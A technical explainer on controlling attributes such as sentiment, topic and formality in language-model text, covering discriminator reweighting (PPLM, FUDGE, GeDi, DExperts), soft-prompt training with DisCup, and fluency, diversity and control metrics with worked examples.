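# Controlling the attributes of text written by language models: discriminators, added modules, pattern instructions and steering vectors

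## What attribute control is and how it is measured

Attribute-controlled text generation, also called controllable or controlled text generation, is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property. This property, or *attribute*, can be a positive sentiment, a topic, a formal style, a length or a set of words that must appear. Typical uses include customer-service replies that stay friendly whatever the customer writes, and reading material in simple vocabulary for language learners. The text must also remain good in other respects, and the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists fluency, helpfulness and diversity among the task's requirements.

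A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt x, and ordinary generation draws a text from this distribution, written P(text | x). Attribute control aims to draw from P(text | x, a), the same distribution restricted to texts that have attribute a. The relative probabilities of those texts don't change, so the output should still be a likely continuation of the prompt as well as having the attribute. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), a paper on guiding generation with a classifier, gives the example of a system that translates Spanish into formal English. Its output must keep the meaning of the Spanish as well as being formal.

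*Rejection sampling* meets the definition exactly, provided that someone can check for the attribute reliably. The procedure is to generate a text, test it, and discard it and start again if it fails. The number of attempts depends on how often the model produces the attribute unaided, with an average of two if half of its texts qualify and ten thousand if one in ten thousand does. Much of the research on attribute control is a search for ways to get close to the same result with less computation.

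### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens.

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each token enters as a vector of numbers, and each layer updates that vector. In the simplified form that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses, the update is a sum:

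new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*. Each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer carries through to later layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a large matrix with one column per vocabulary token, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. The result is one raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

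P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. With T = 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a number to one logit multiplies that token's weight before the final rescaling, so adding ln 3 triples the weight. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text, so programs often draw tokens at random, sometimes only from the few most probable, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Tokens*.

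### Bayes' rule for the next token

The definition of control concerns whole texts, but the model works token by token. Bayes' rule connects the two. Take an unfinished text (the prefix) and a candidate next token t. The probability that t comes next *and* that the finished text has attribute a can take two forms:

P(t | prefix) × P(a | prefix + t) = P(a | prefix) × P(t | prefix, a)

Dividing by P(a | prefix) isolates the quantity that control needs:

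P(t | prefix, a) = P(t | prefix) × P(a | prefix + t) / P(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the results to sum to one. The controlled probability of a token is therefore proportional to the model's own probability for it multiplied by the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next.

Yang and Klein illustrate the rule with a choice between "want" and "prefer" when the goal is formality. Here is a version with invented numbers, for the prefix "Do you" and a vocabulary of three tokens:

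| Next token | Base model's probability | Chance that the finished text is formal | Product | Controlled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| like | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| prefer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The products sum to 0.30, the chance that the base model would finish the sentence formally. "Prefer" raises that chance from 0.30 to 0.90, so its own probability triples. "Want" remains the most likely word because formal sentences can begin that way too. If the middle column were exactly right at every step, this procedure would discard no samples and still draw from the same distribution as rejection sampling.

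The middle column is the hard part because the *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether a text has the attribute, has to make its estimate from a few words, before the rest of the text is written. The base model's column also matters. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to whole texts and warns that, without the base model's factor, a generator optimized only for the discriminator's score soon drifts into unrealistic text that reads badly despite its high score.

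### Soft attributes and hard constraints

Sentiment, style and topic are *soft* attributes, meaning that they come in degrees and people can disagree about them. When Dathathri and colleagues asked for negative sentiment after "The potato", their system continued with "is a pretty bad idea", which most readers would call negative, though no rule settles it. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that a program can check exactly, such as "at most fifty words, including the word *waterproof*". A text of fifty-one words fails this constraint regardless of its quality.

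The difference affects the choice of method. A modest shift in probabilities can make a text somewhat warmer, but with the same shift the text will meet a word limit only some of the time. Exact checking also has a weakness, because the program tests only the rule that someone wrote down. Yang and Klein built a program to check whether the second line of a couplet had the right metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. When they ran it on the closing lines of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, 45% passed.

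### Where control can enter

Control can enter at five points between the training of a model and the delivery of a text.

| Place | What the method does there | Method families |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains the model, or trains small modules beside a frozen one | Control codes, fine-tuning, training with a discriminator, adapters, residual and cross-attention modules |
| Prompt | Changes the input | Written instructions, instructions in a pattern notation, soft prompts (trained vectors in place of words) |
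| Activations | Changes the vectors inside the model during generation | Steering vectors, gradient-based guidance |
| Logits | Changes the scores of candidate next tokens | Discriminators that reweight tokens, enforcement of a pattern |
| Finished outputs | Keeps some texts and discards others | Rejection sampling, ranking |

Many methods span two rows. For example, a pattern notation works through the prompt, but the model usually needs some training before it can follow the notation. The available methods also depend on access to the model. Someone who uses it only through a chat service can often do no more than change the prompt and choose among outputs.

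*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) is the classic example of control through the weights. It trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, with a *control code* at the start of every training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. The model learned P(text | code) directly, so it needed no discriminator during generation. Given the opening "A knife", the model continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well" under the code Reviews, and with a stabbing and a scream under Horror. Additional codes could set a review's star rating, and an invented web address could suggest a topic and a date.

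The method was inflexible because the main list of codes was fixed before training, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. A code also reproduces other features typical of the texts it labelled. Liang and colleagues describe training data in which positive texts are often about science and negative ones about finance. A model trained on such data may treat the topic as part of the sentiment.

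Choosing among finished outputs doesn't require training the generator, but it can only pick from what the generator already produces. Dathathri and colleagues drew several texts from an unmodified GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and kept the one that scored best for the attribute. The share of texts that human annotators judged to have the intended sentiment rose from 19.3% to 41.5%. For topics, the share rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%. They say the gain was larger for sentiment because an unmodified model already produces negative passages fairly often.

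Attribute control has shifted from training a model's weights towards writing prompts. CTRL appeared in September 2019. Three months later, Dathathri and colleagues showed that a small classifier could guide a frozen model, which removed the need to retrain for each attribute. Yang and Klein simplified the idea in 2021 by working only on the logits. In the same years, other researchers developed soft prompts and adapters, which add a small number of trainable parameters and leave the rest unchanged. Later, instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests in ordinary language, let users simply ask for a friendly reply. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general shift from fine-tuning to prompting, and note that small changes in a prompt's wording can still change the results considerably. Liang and colleagues urge researchers to include prompting among their baselines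 because it remains effective in many cases.

### Measuring control

*Control success* is the share of outputs that have the requested attribute. A program can check a hard constraint, but someone must still define success. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, asked Llama 2, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, to include four given words. Given a plain instruction and no examples, the model included at least one of the words in 89.8% of its texts and all four in 27.6%. The definition also matters when texts must have more than one attribute. If 80% of texts are positive and 80% are on topic, the average is 80%, but as few as 60% may be both. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) therefore counts a text as a success only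 when both attributes match the request.

Researchers usually measure soft attributes with a classifier trained on labelled texts, such as film or restaurant reviews, and the classifier's errors affect the result. Lorandi and Belz applied three sentiment classifiers to the output of GeDi, a system that steers generation with a second language model. Measured control success was 97.6% with one classifier and 81.0% with another, so they average the results of all three. The evaluating classifier should also differ from any classifier that guided the generation, since a generator can learn or exploit the guiding classifier's quirks. Dathathri and colleagues trained their guiding classifier on one collection of film reviews and their evaluating classifier on another.

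With only two classes, positive and negative, even uncontrolled text will match the requested class about half the time by chance. In that experiment, the unmodified GPT-2 scored 52.2% with the external classifier and 19.3% with human annotators. The annotators could answer "neither", which probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Measuring fluency and variety

*Perplexity* is the most common automatic measure of fluency. It expresses how unlikely a text is by a language model's estimate, generally a different model from the one that wrote it. If the scoring model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values are taken to mean more fluent text, but perplexity actually measures predictability. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, that repeated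 passages improve the score, and that punctuation alone can change it considerably. In Yang and Klein's couplet test, Shakespeare's lines had a mean perplexity of 334, against 44 for GPT-2's.

*SLOR*, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for rare words. For a text S of n tokens,

SLOR(S) = (ln P(S) − ln U(S)) / n

where P(S) is the language model's probability for the text and U(S) is the product of the general frequencies of its tokens, regardless of context. Higher is better. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, explain the idea with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Suppose that "France" has a probability of 1/100 in this position and 1/10,000 in general, and that "Tuvalu" has 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000. Perplexity counts the second sentence as less fluent. SLOR treats the two alike, because the context makes each name a hundred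 times more likely than usual. On 2,955 machine-shortened sentences, SLOR had a correlation of 0.454 with human fluency ratings, against 0.325 for perplexity. That is better, though still loose. Nor does the correction deal with repetition: the second copy of a sentence is easy to predict from the first, while its words are as rare in general as before, so SLOR goes up.

Variety is measured separately, usually with *Distinct-n*, the number of different n-word sequences in a body of output divided by the total number of such sequences. "The food was good and the service was good" has nine words, six of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.67. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced a near-identical ratio for dialogue systems that answered "I don't know" to almost anything.

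Distinct-n depends heavily on how much text is measured, because common words recur as the amount of text grows. Dathathri and colleagues report a Distinct-1 of 0.36 for their method on topic control, using 60 texts per topic. Lorandi and Belz, using thousands of prompts, report 0.060 for the same method. Scores can therefore be compared within a study but rarely between studies.

### Ratings by people and by language models

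Human ratings remain the standard measure of soft attributes. In the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, three annotators judged each text without knowing which method had produced it. They rated its fluency from 1 to 5 and, for pairs of texts, marked which one had the attribute, or chose "both" or "neither". Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model rate the texts from written instructions.

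*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested how well ten recent language models could replace human raters. The models rated over 500 sentences for sentiment and over 500 for toxicity on several scales. After conversion to a common scale from 1 to 7, their average rating differed from the human average by 0.11 points. For toxicity, the models came much closer to human ratings than two standard classifiers, with an average deviation of 0.16 points against 0.82 and 1.03. But changing the rating scale alone could shift the result by up to 0.93 points, and the choice of rating model mattered more than any other decision. Another language model wrote the test sentences for the study, and they were tidy. Broken or repetitive output from an over-controlled generator may be harder to rate.

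### Why the measures belong together

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. If the target is positive sentiment, a program that prints the same cheerful, grammatical sentence every time has perfect control and good fluency, but no variety. The unmodified base model is fluent and varied, but nothing steers it toward the target. Random words score very well on Distinct-n, which measures variety, but they aren't fluent.

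Real systems can come surprisingly close to these extremes. Dathathri and colleagues compared their method with a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positive sentiment. The fine-tuned model scored 77.8% on the external classifier, close to the 78.8% of their own best variant, and had the highest Distinct-1 in the comparison, at 0.54. But its perplexity was 217, against 47 for their variant, and annotators in paired comparisons found the requested sentiment in only 13.3% of its texts.

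CTRL shows a different imbalance in the tests by Lorandi and Belz. It had the best fluency score of any topic-control system, with a SLOR of 15.0, but its Distinct-1, a measure of word diversity, was only 0.6%, while every other system scored at least 5%. It hit the requested topic 40.6% of the time, partly because it has no code for world news, one of the four topics. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer case, in which sentences had to combine two kinds of character trait. One version of Ctrl-G, a system that enforces constraints during generation, accepted sentences with either kind. It had the lowest perplexity in the comparison, about 20, but none of its sentences combined both kinds.

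The choice of measure can thus determine which system looks best, and so can the setting at which a system runs. Most methods have an adjustable strength, and increasing it tends to improve control but reduce fluency. When Dathathri and colleagues turned on their sentiment guidance, without selecting among outputs, the success rate according to annotators rose from 19.3% to 39.6%, and the fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Another method with 35% success and a fluency rating of 3.5 might well be better, but it would rank second in a table that reported only control.

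## Discriminators that reweight each next token

A program that applies Bayes' rule at each step needs an estimate of the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, four systems published between 2019 and 2021, supply that estimate or a substitute for it. All four leave the base model frozen, but they differ in what needs training beforehand and in how much computation each token requires.

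### A worked example

Suppose that a base model has written "The food was" and that the goal is a positive restaurant review. With invented numbers and a vocabulary of four words, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Base probability | Discriminator's score | Controlled probability | With the score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
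| served | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Each controlled probability is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by the sum of all four products (0.545). "Cold" becomes unlikely, while the probability of "served", which is neutral, falls only slightly.

Many systems apply stronger guidance than Bayes' rule would give by raising the score to a power ω > 1, which is the same as adding ω × ln(score) to the token's logit. The last column shows ω = 2. If the base model then finished the sentence without guidance, the chance of a positive text would be 0.83, compared with 0.75 using the plain score and 0.55 with no guidance at all.

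Stronger reweighting has the drawback of narrowing the choice of words. "Good" and "delicious" have a combined probability of 40% in the base model, 67% after ordinary reweighting and 81% after squaring. At ω = 30, their combined probability is practically 100%, and "delicious", the base model's least likely word, becomes the most likely at 63%. At still higher values, the program would write "delicious" every time.

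### PPLM: gradients that change the activations

PPLM, the system that Dathathri and colleagues built, doesn't score candidate tokens one by one. It changes the model's record of the text so far. For each earlier token, every attention layer stores a *key*, which later tokens use to find it, and a *value*, the information they take from it. PPLM shifts these stored vectors slightly, and the model continues as if it had read a somewhat different text. Each new token takes four steps:

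1. The base model runs and produces probabilities for the next token.
2. A small attribute model estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute.
3. The program works backwards through the network to find the gradient, the direction in which a change to the stored vectors would raise that estimate fastest. It moves the vectors a small step that way, and usually repeats the process 3 to 10 times.
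4. The base model runs again with the altered vectors, and the program draws a token from the new probabilities.

With H for the stored vectors, ΔH for the accumulated change and g for the gradient of ln P(a | H + ΔH), each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

where α sets the size of the step and γ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients.

The attribute model can be as simple as a list of topic words, which needs no training. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the base model gives those words as the next token. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier, with about a thousand parameters per attribute, on the average of the base model's final activations.

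Two steps help keep the text fluent. The gradient includes a penalty for moving the next-token distribution far from the original one. The program then blends the two distributions by raising each token's altered probability to a power γ, between 0.8 and 0.95, and multiplying the result by the original probability raised to the power 1 − γ.

The experiments used a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Across seven topics, gradient guidance raised the share of texts that annotators judged on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. The effect extended to words outside the topic lists. One text steered towards science contained "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", its first word from the list. For sentiment, guidance combined with picking the best of several outputs reached 73.7%. In a direct comparison, PPLM, using a tiny classifier, scored 70.0%, close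 to the 76.7% scored by CTRL, a model trained from scratch for control.

### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished texts

PPLM's sentiment classifier judges the text only as far as the next token, which can be misleading. For example, "I expected to hate this restaurant, but" looks negative as a finished text because "hate" is its only emotional word, yet most reviews that begin this way go on to praise the restaurant. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the finished review will have the desired sentiment, averaged over all the ways the base model might complete it. An ordinary classifier trained on whole reviews instead scores the fragment as if it were a complete review. It has also seen few fragments in training, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary.

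Yang and Klein solved this by changing the training data. They cut each labelled text after every token and gave each resulting opening the label of the whole text. A positive review that begins "The food was cold, but the staff were lovely" therefore supplies "The food was cold" as a positive example. If 30% of the training texts with that opening are positive, the classifier minimizes its error by giving the opening a score of 0.30, the kind of estimate the rule requires.

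The match is exact only if the training texts resemble what the base model would write. Yang and Klein trained their discriminators for poetry and topics on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 itself, and their discriminator for formality on an existing collection of labelled sentences.

To choose each token, FUDGE runs the base model once and keeps the 200 most likely candidates. The classifier scores the text with each candidate appended. FUDGE then multiplies each candidate's probability by its score and samples the next token from the results. The classifier can be a small network of an older type that needs less compute, as long as it divides text into the same tokens as the base model. FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, whereas PPLM needs access to the model's internals.

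The forecast lets the system prepare for a constraint several words away. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too early, so the system first wrote "pretty", which allowed the line to end in "pretty clear".

FUDGE met all three requirements of the couplet test (metre, rhyme and sentence ending) in 44% of attempts, against 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. Yang and Klein suspect that information about metre and rhyme is hard to extract from the last layer of GPT-2, which PPLM's classifiers use. In the topic test, human raters marked 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, against 45% for PPLM without selection among outputs, and found FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent. A cruder method, which added a constant to the logit of every topic word, often repeated those words, and its fluency rating was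 2.50, against 4.21 for FUDGE.

The gains in translation were smaller. FUDGE raised the average formality score of English translations from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, stayed at about 22. When a separate model rewrote the finished translations, formality reached 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.6 because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning.

### GeDi: a language model as the classifier

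FUDGE's classifier has to read every candidate separately, which is practical for 200 tokens but not for a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary with two runs of a smaller language model. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews, each with a code for positive or negative at the start, as in CTRL. At every step, this guide reads the text so far under both codes, and each run gives a probability for every possible next token. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the results into a score:

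P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)]

Here "text" includes the candidate token. Suppose "The food was" is equally likely under both codes, and the guide then gives "good" a probability of 0.36 under the positive code and 0.04 under the negative one. The score for "good" is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90, as in the table. A word with a probability of 0.20 under both codes scores 0.50.

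The comparison also cancels out whatever the two classes share. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under either code, so the word gains no advantage. Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of book chapters. Annotators thought 61% of the positive continuations resembled film reviews when the guide wrote them itself, compared with 2% when it steered the larger GPT-2 XL. The steered texts also scored higher for positivity, at 3.65 out of 5, than those from PPLM (3.53), the guide alone (3.36) and GPT-2 XL without control (3.18).

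GeDi departs from Bayes' rule by averaging the guide's evidence over the length of the text, raising the score to the power of 30 and removing many low-scoring candidates. The averaging makes each new token count for less as the text grows, which probably explains why such a large exponent works.

A discriminator with reasonable estimates can still worsen a generator's output. For example, one used to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language sometimes made it stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the discriminator couldn't give a text a high probability of being harmless until the text had ended, and so favoured ending it early. They corrected this by building in an assumption that texts are harmless. With that change, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and rated language quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4.

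### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, skip the class probability. They fine-tune one language model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with its opposite. At each step, they combine the logits of the base model (z), the expert (z⁺) and the anti-expert (z⁻):

new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

The method multiplies each token's base probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α before the final rescaling, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert assign to the token. A token gains weight if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

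Suppose the two models agree with the scores in the example. The ratio P⁺ / P⁻ is then 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 for "good", 1/9 for "cold", 1 for "served" and 19 for "delicious". With α = 1, the controlled probabilities are about 0.55, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.39. Ordinary reweighting left "served" at 0.28. DExperts lowers it further because it multiplies by the odds of the attribute, which have no upper limit, whereas ordinary reweighting multiplies by a probability, which can't exceed 1. The same value of α therefore changes the probabilities much more than the same value of ω.

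The program first discards the base model's least likely tokens, keeping the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability. The experts can then reorder only the remaining tokens, so they can't bring back implausible ones.

Liu and colleagues compared the systems on GPT-2 Large, with α = 3.2 for sentiment and 2.0 for toxicity. "Negative prompts" are openings that GPT-2 continued 25 times without producing any positive text.

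| System | Positive texts, neutral prompts | Positive texts, negative prompts | Perplexity, positive sentiment | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | Perplexity, toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29 | 52.0% | 25 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142 | 51.8% | 33 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58 | 21.7% | 60 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 46 | 12.8% | 32 |

DExperts had the strongest control and a lower perplexity than GeDi on both tasks. PPLM's perplexity of 142 reflects occasional outputs that broke down completely. On negative prompts, even DExperts usually failed to make the text positive. The sentiment test may favour DExperts somewhat, because the evaluating classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts. But GeDi did slightly worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on that collection, so the shared training source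 is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two methods.

The experts needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning to bring toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. The method also worked on a GPT-3 model that Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's API, which returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The model's chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

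### What each token costs

| System | Training beforehand | Computation for each token | Time for a text of up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | None | One run of the base model | 0.09 seconds |
| PPLM | None for a word list; otherwise a single-layer classifier | Several forward and backward runs of the base model | 25.4 seconds |
| FUDGE | A small classifier, on unfinished texts | One run of the base model; the classifier on up to 200 candidates | Not in this test |
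| GeDi | One language model with class codes | One run of the base model; two of the guide | 0.28 seconds |
| DExperts | Two language models | One run each of the base model, expert and anti-expert | 0.19 to 0.33 seconds |

Liu and colleagues measured these times on the same type of graphics processor. They didn't time FUDGE, but Yang and Klein needed 15 minutes to generate 420 texts with it and a few hours with PPLM. PPLM takes the least computation to prepare and by far the most to generate text, so it is suitable for trying out an attribute but a poor choice for serving many users. A developer can also use a discriminator to train the generator itself, which removes the extra computation at each token.

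### How too much guidance damages a text

Strong guidance magnifies the discriminator's errors. In the example, the scores for "good" and "delicious" differ by only 0.05, less than many classifiers' margin of error. That gap hardly matters at ω = 1, but at ω = 30 it outweighs the base model's probabilities, which favor "good" three to one. Those probabilities keep the sentence grammatical and coherent, so a generator that overrides them will eventually choose a word that doesn't fit.

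An ill-fitting word can lead to further errors because it becomes part of the text that the base model has to continue. That text is now unlike the training data of both the base model and the discriminator. Sequential Monte Carlo can limit such errors by developing several unfinished texts in parallel and dropping the weaker ones, but this takes more computation.

Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sentiment control and fluency as they varied α between −3.4 and 3.4. They settled on 3.2 because further increases reduced fluency more for each gain in control. Fluency can fall much further with other combinations of model and prompt. In *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), FUDGE raised average perplexity from 33 to 368 on highly toxic prompts across five newer models.

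### Language practice for beginners

The original experiments used models that are now very old, but the technique also works on larger, instruction-tuned ones. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) used FUDGE to keep a Japanese conversation partner at a learner's level. The base model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is openly available and has 72 billion parameters. The discriminator was ModernBERT, a small text-reading network, fine-tuned on every prefix of Japanese sentences labelled with one of five difficulty levels. This training took 15.5 hours on one graphics processor.

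At each step, the program took the 50 most likely tokens and blended two sets of logits:

new logits = λ × classifier's logits for the target level + (1 − λ) × base model's logits

This formula also reduces the base model's influence as λ rises. At λ = 0.8, it multiplies the base logits by 0.2, so a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only about 2.5 times as likely, before the classifier's effect is counted. Jin and colleagues suspect that the limit of 50 candidates kept the text fluent despite this. Fluency fell sharply above λ = 0.9, and they chose 0.8 for their study with learners.

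The study compared FUDGE with a simple prompt naming the learner's level, a detailed prompt with an example dialogue and 100 known expressions, and a method that generated five replies and kept the one with the easiest vocabulary. Six university students of Japanese, mostly beginners, held a six-turn spoken conversation with each version without knowing which was which. After every reply, the students marked the words they didn't know and reported whether they understood the overall meaning.

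| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood | Naturalness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.8 | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

With the prompts, the language became harder as the conversation went on, whereas FUDGE kept it at a steady level. The influence of a prompt given at the start can fade, while the discriminator acts on every token. Six students and about 36 replies per method are too few for precise estimates, and scores varied widely between students. Even so, the gap between 58% and 83% is large enough to take seriously.

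The automatic test showed a smaller difference. Jin and colleagues simulated 75 conversations between a tutor model and a student model, and measured the share of tokens above the target level. It was 15.7% with the simple prompt, 13.3% with FUDGE at λ = 0.8 and 11.9% at λ = 0.9. With GPT-4, choosing the best of five replies, it was 13.1%. FUDGE couldn't run on GPT-4 because it needs the model's full output distribution, which OpenAI doesn't provide.

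### Headlines, rewards and contrasting prompts

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) combines two discriminators. One detects devices that attract readers, such as a question or an emotional angle, and the other detects clickbait. Both learned from unfinished headlines, and short fragments counted for less because a word or two reveals little about style. At each step, the program adds a multiple of the first discriminator's score to each candidate token's log-probability and subtracts a multiple of the second's.

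The clickbait classifier separated neutral from clickbait headlines almost perfectly, but a language model had written all the clickbait examples, which probably made the task easy. Aperstein and colleagues give only examples of the rewriting, with mixed results. With the penalty on, the rewrite of a report that Lockheed Martin had won a Pentagon contract added the question "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" Neither the source nor the version written without the penalty contained that insinuation.

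A *reward model*, a network trained to score answers as human raters would, can also replace the discriminator. The program adds a multiple of each candidate's reward to its logit. But reward models usually learn from complete answers, so they have the same difficulty with unfinished text as ordinary classifiers.

Wang and colleagues class the subtraction in DExperts as *contrastive decoding*, a family of methods that steer generation by the difference between two sets of predictions. Some newer methods in this family need no specially trained experts. ROSE, a method for making answers safer, contrasts a model's predictions under opposing prompts, and context-aware decoding contrasts predictions made with and without supporting text. In both, a second run of the same model replaces the anti-expert, so the large model must run twice for every token.

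## Training a generator with a discriminator

When a discriminator trains the generator instead of reweighting its tokens, it runs only during training, so generation takes little longer than with the base model. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) found that generating 20 tokens took 0.78 seconds with an unmodified GPT-2 Large, 0.94 seconds with their trained system and 2.54 seconds with DExperts.

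However, a new attribute usually needs its own training run, and the strength of control is harder to adjust after training. Training also builds the discriminator's errors into the generator.

### DisCup: a soft prompt that learns from a classifier

DisCup trains a *soft prompt*, a short series of vectors placed before the input, and leaves the base model frozen. Developers usually train such vectors on texts that have the desired attribute, raising the probability of each next word in those texts. Zhang and Song found that vectors trained this way also pick up other features of the texts. They trained a soft prompt for positive sentiment on film reviews, and about 70% of the texts generated with it contained film vocabulary such as "movie" or "director". After "In fact the team was on its way to", the model wrote "a $5 million budget in only two days" and went on to discuss a movie.

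DisCup takes its target words from the base model instead. At each position in a training text, it goes through four steps:

1. The frozen base model reads the text so far, and the program keeps the k most likely next tokens (70 for positive sentiment).
2. The discriminator scores the text with each candidate c appended. The score d(c) is the estimated chance that the text has the attribute.
3. A softmax with temperature τ turns the scores into target weights s(c). The same calculation on 1 − d(c) gives avoidance weights s′(c).
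4. The base model reads the text again with the soft prompt in front, which gives each candidate a new probability p(c). Training adjusts the soft prompt to reduce the loss.

The formulas are

s(c) = exp(d(c) / τ) / Σ exp(d(c′) / τ)

loss = − Σ s(c) ln p(c) − Σ s′(c) ln(1 − p(c))

The first sum is the *likelihood* term, which falls as favoured candidates become more probable. The second is the *unlikelihood* term, which falls as disfavoured candidates become less probable. For "The food was", the earlier scores give these weights:

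| Candidate | Base probability | Discriminator's score | Target weight, τ = 0.1 | Target weight, τ = 0.005 | Avoidance weight, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| served | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Zhang and Song chose τ = 0.005 for positive sentiment. At that temperature, a gap of 0.05 between two scores makes one target about 22,000 times the other, so the loss reduces to −ln p(delicious) − ln(1 − p(cold)). With the base model's probabilities, the loss is 2.30 + 0.36 = 2.66. If training raised "delicious" to 0.50 and lowered "cold" to 0.05, it would be 0.74.

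The first training step changes each logit in proportion to the slope of the loss. With the likelihood term alone, the relative changes would be a rise of 0.90 for "delicious" and a fall of 0.30 for each of the other three words. Adding the unlikelihood term increases the rise for "delicious" to 0.94, doubles the fall for "cold" to 0.60, and reduces the fall for "good" and "served" to 0.17 each. The logit of "good" still falls, although it is a positive word.

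These targets are far from the Bayes posterior, which gave "good" 0.50 and "delicious" 0.17. The base model's probabilities determine which candidates enter the list but don't otherwise affect the targets. Ten trained vectors can't make the model put nearly all its probability on one word in every context, which probably explains why the output stays reasonably varied. The discriminator is also an ordinary sentiment classifier, not trained on unfinished texts as FUDGE's is.

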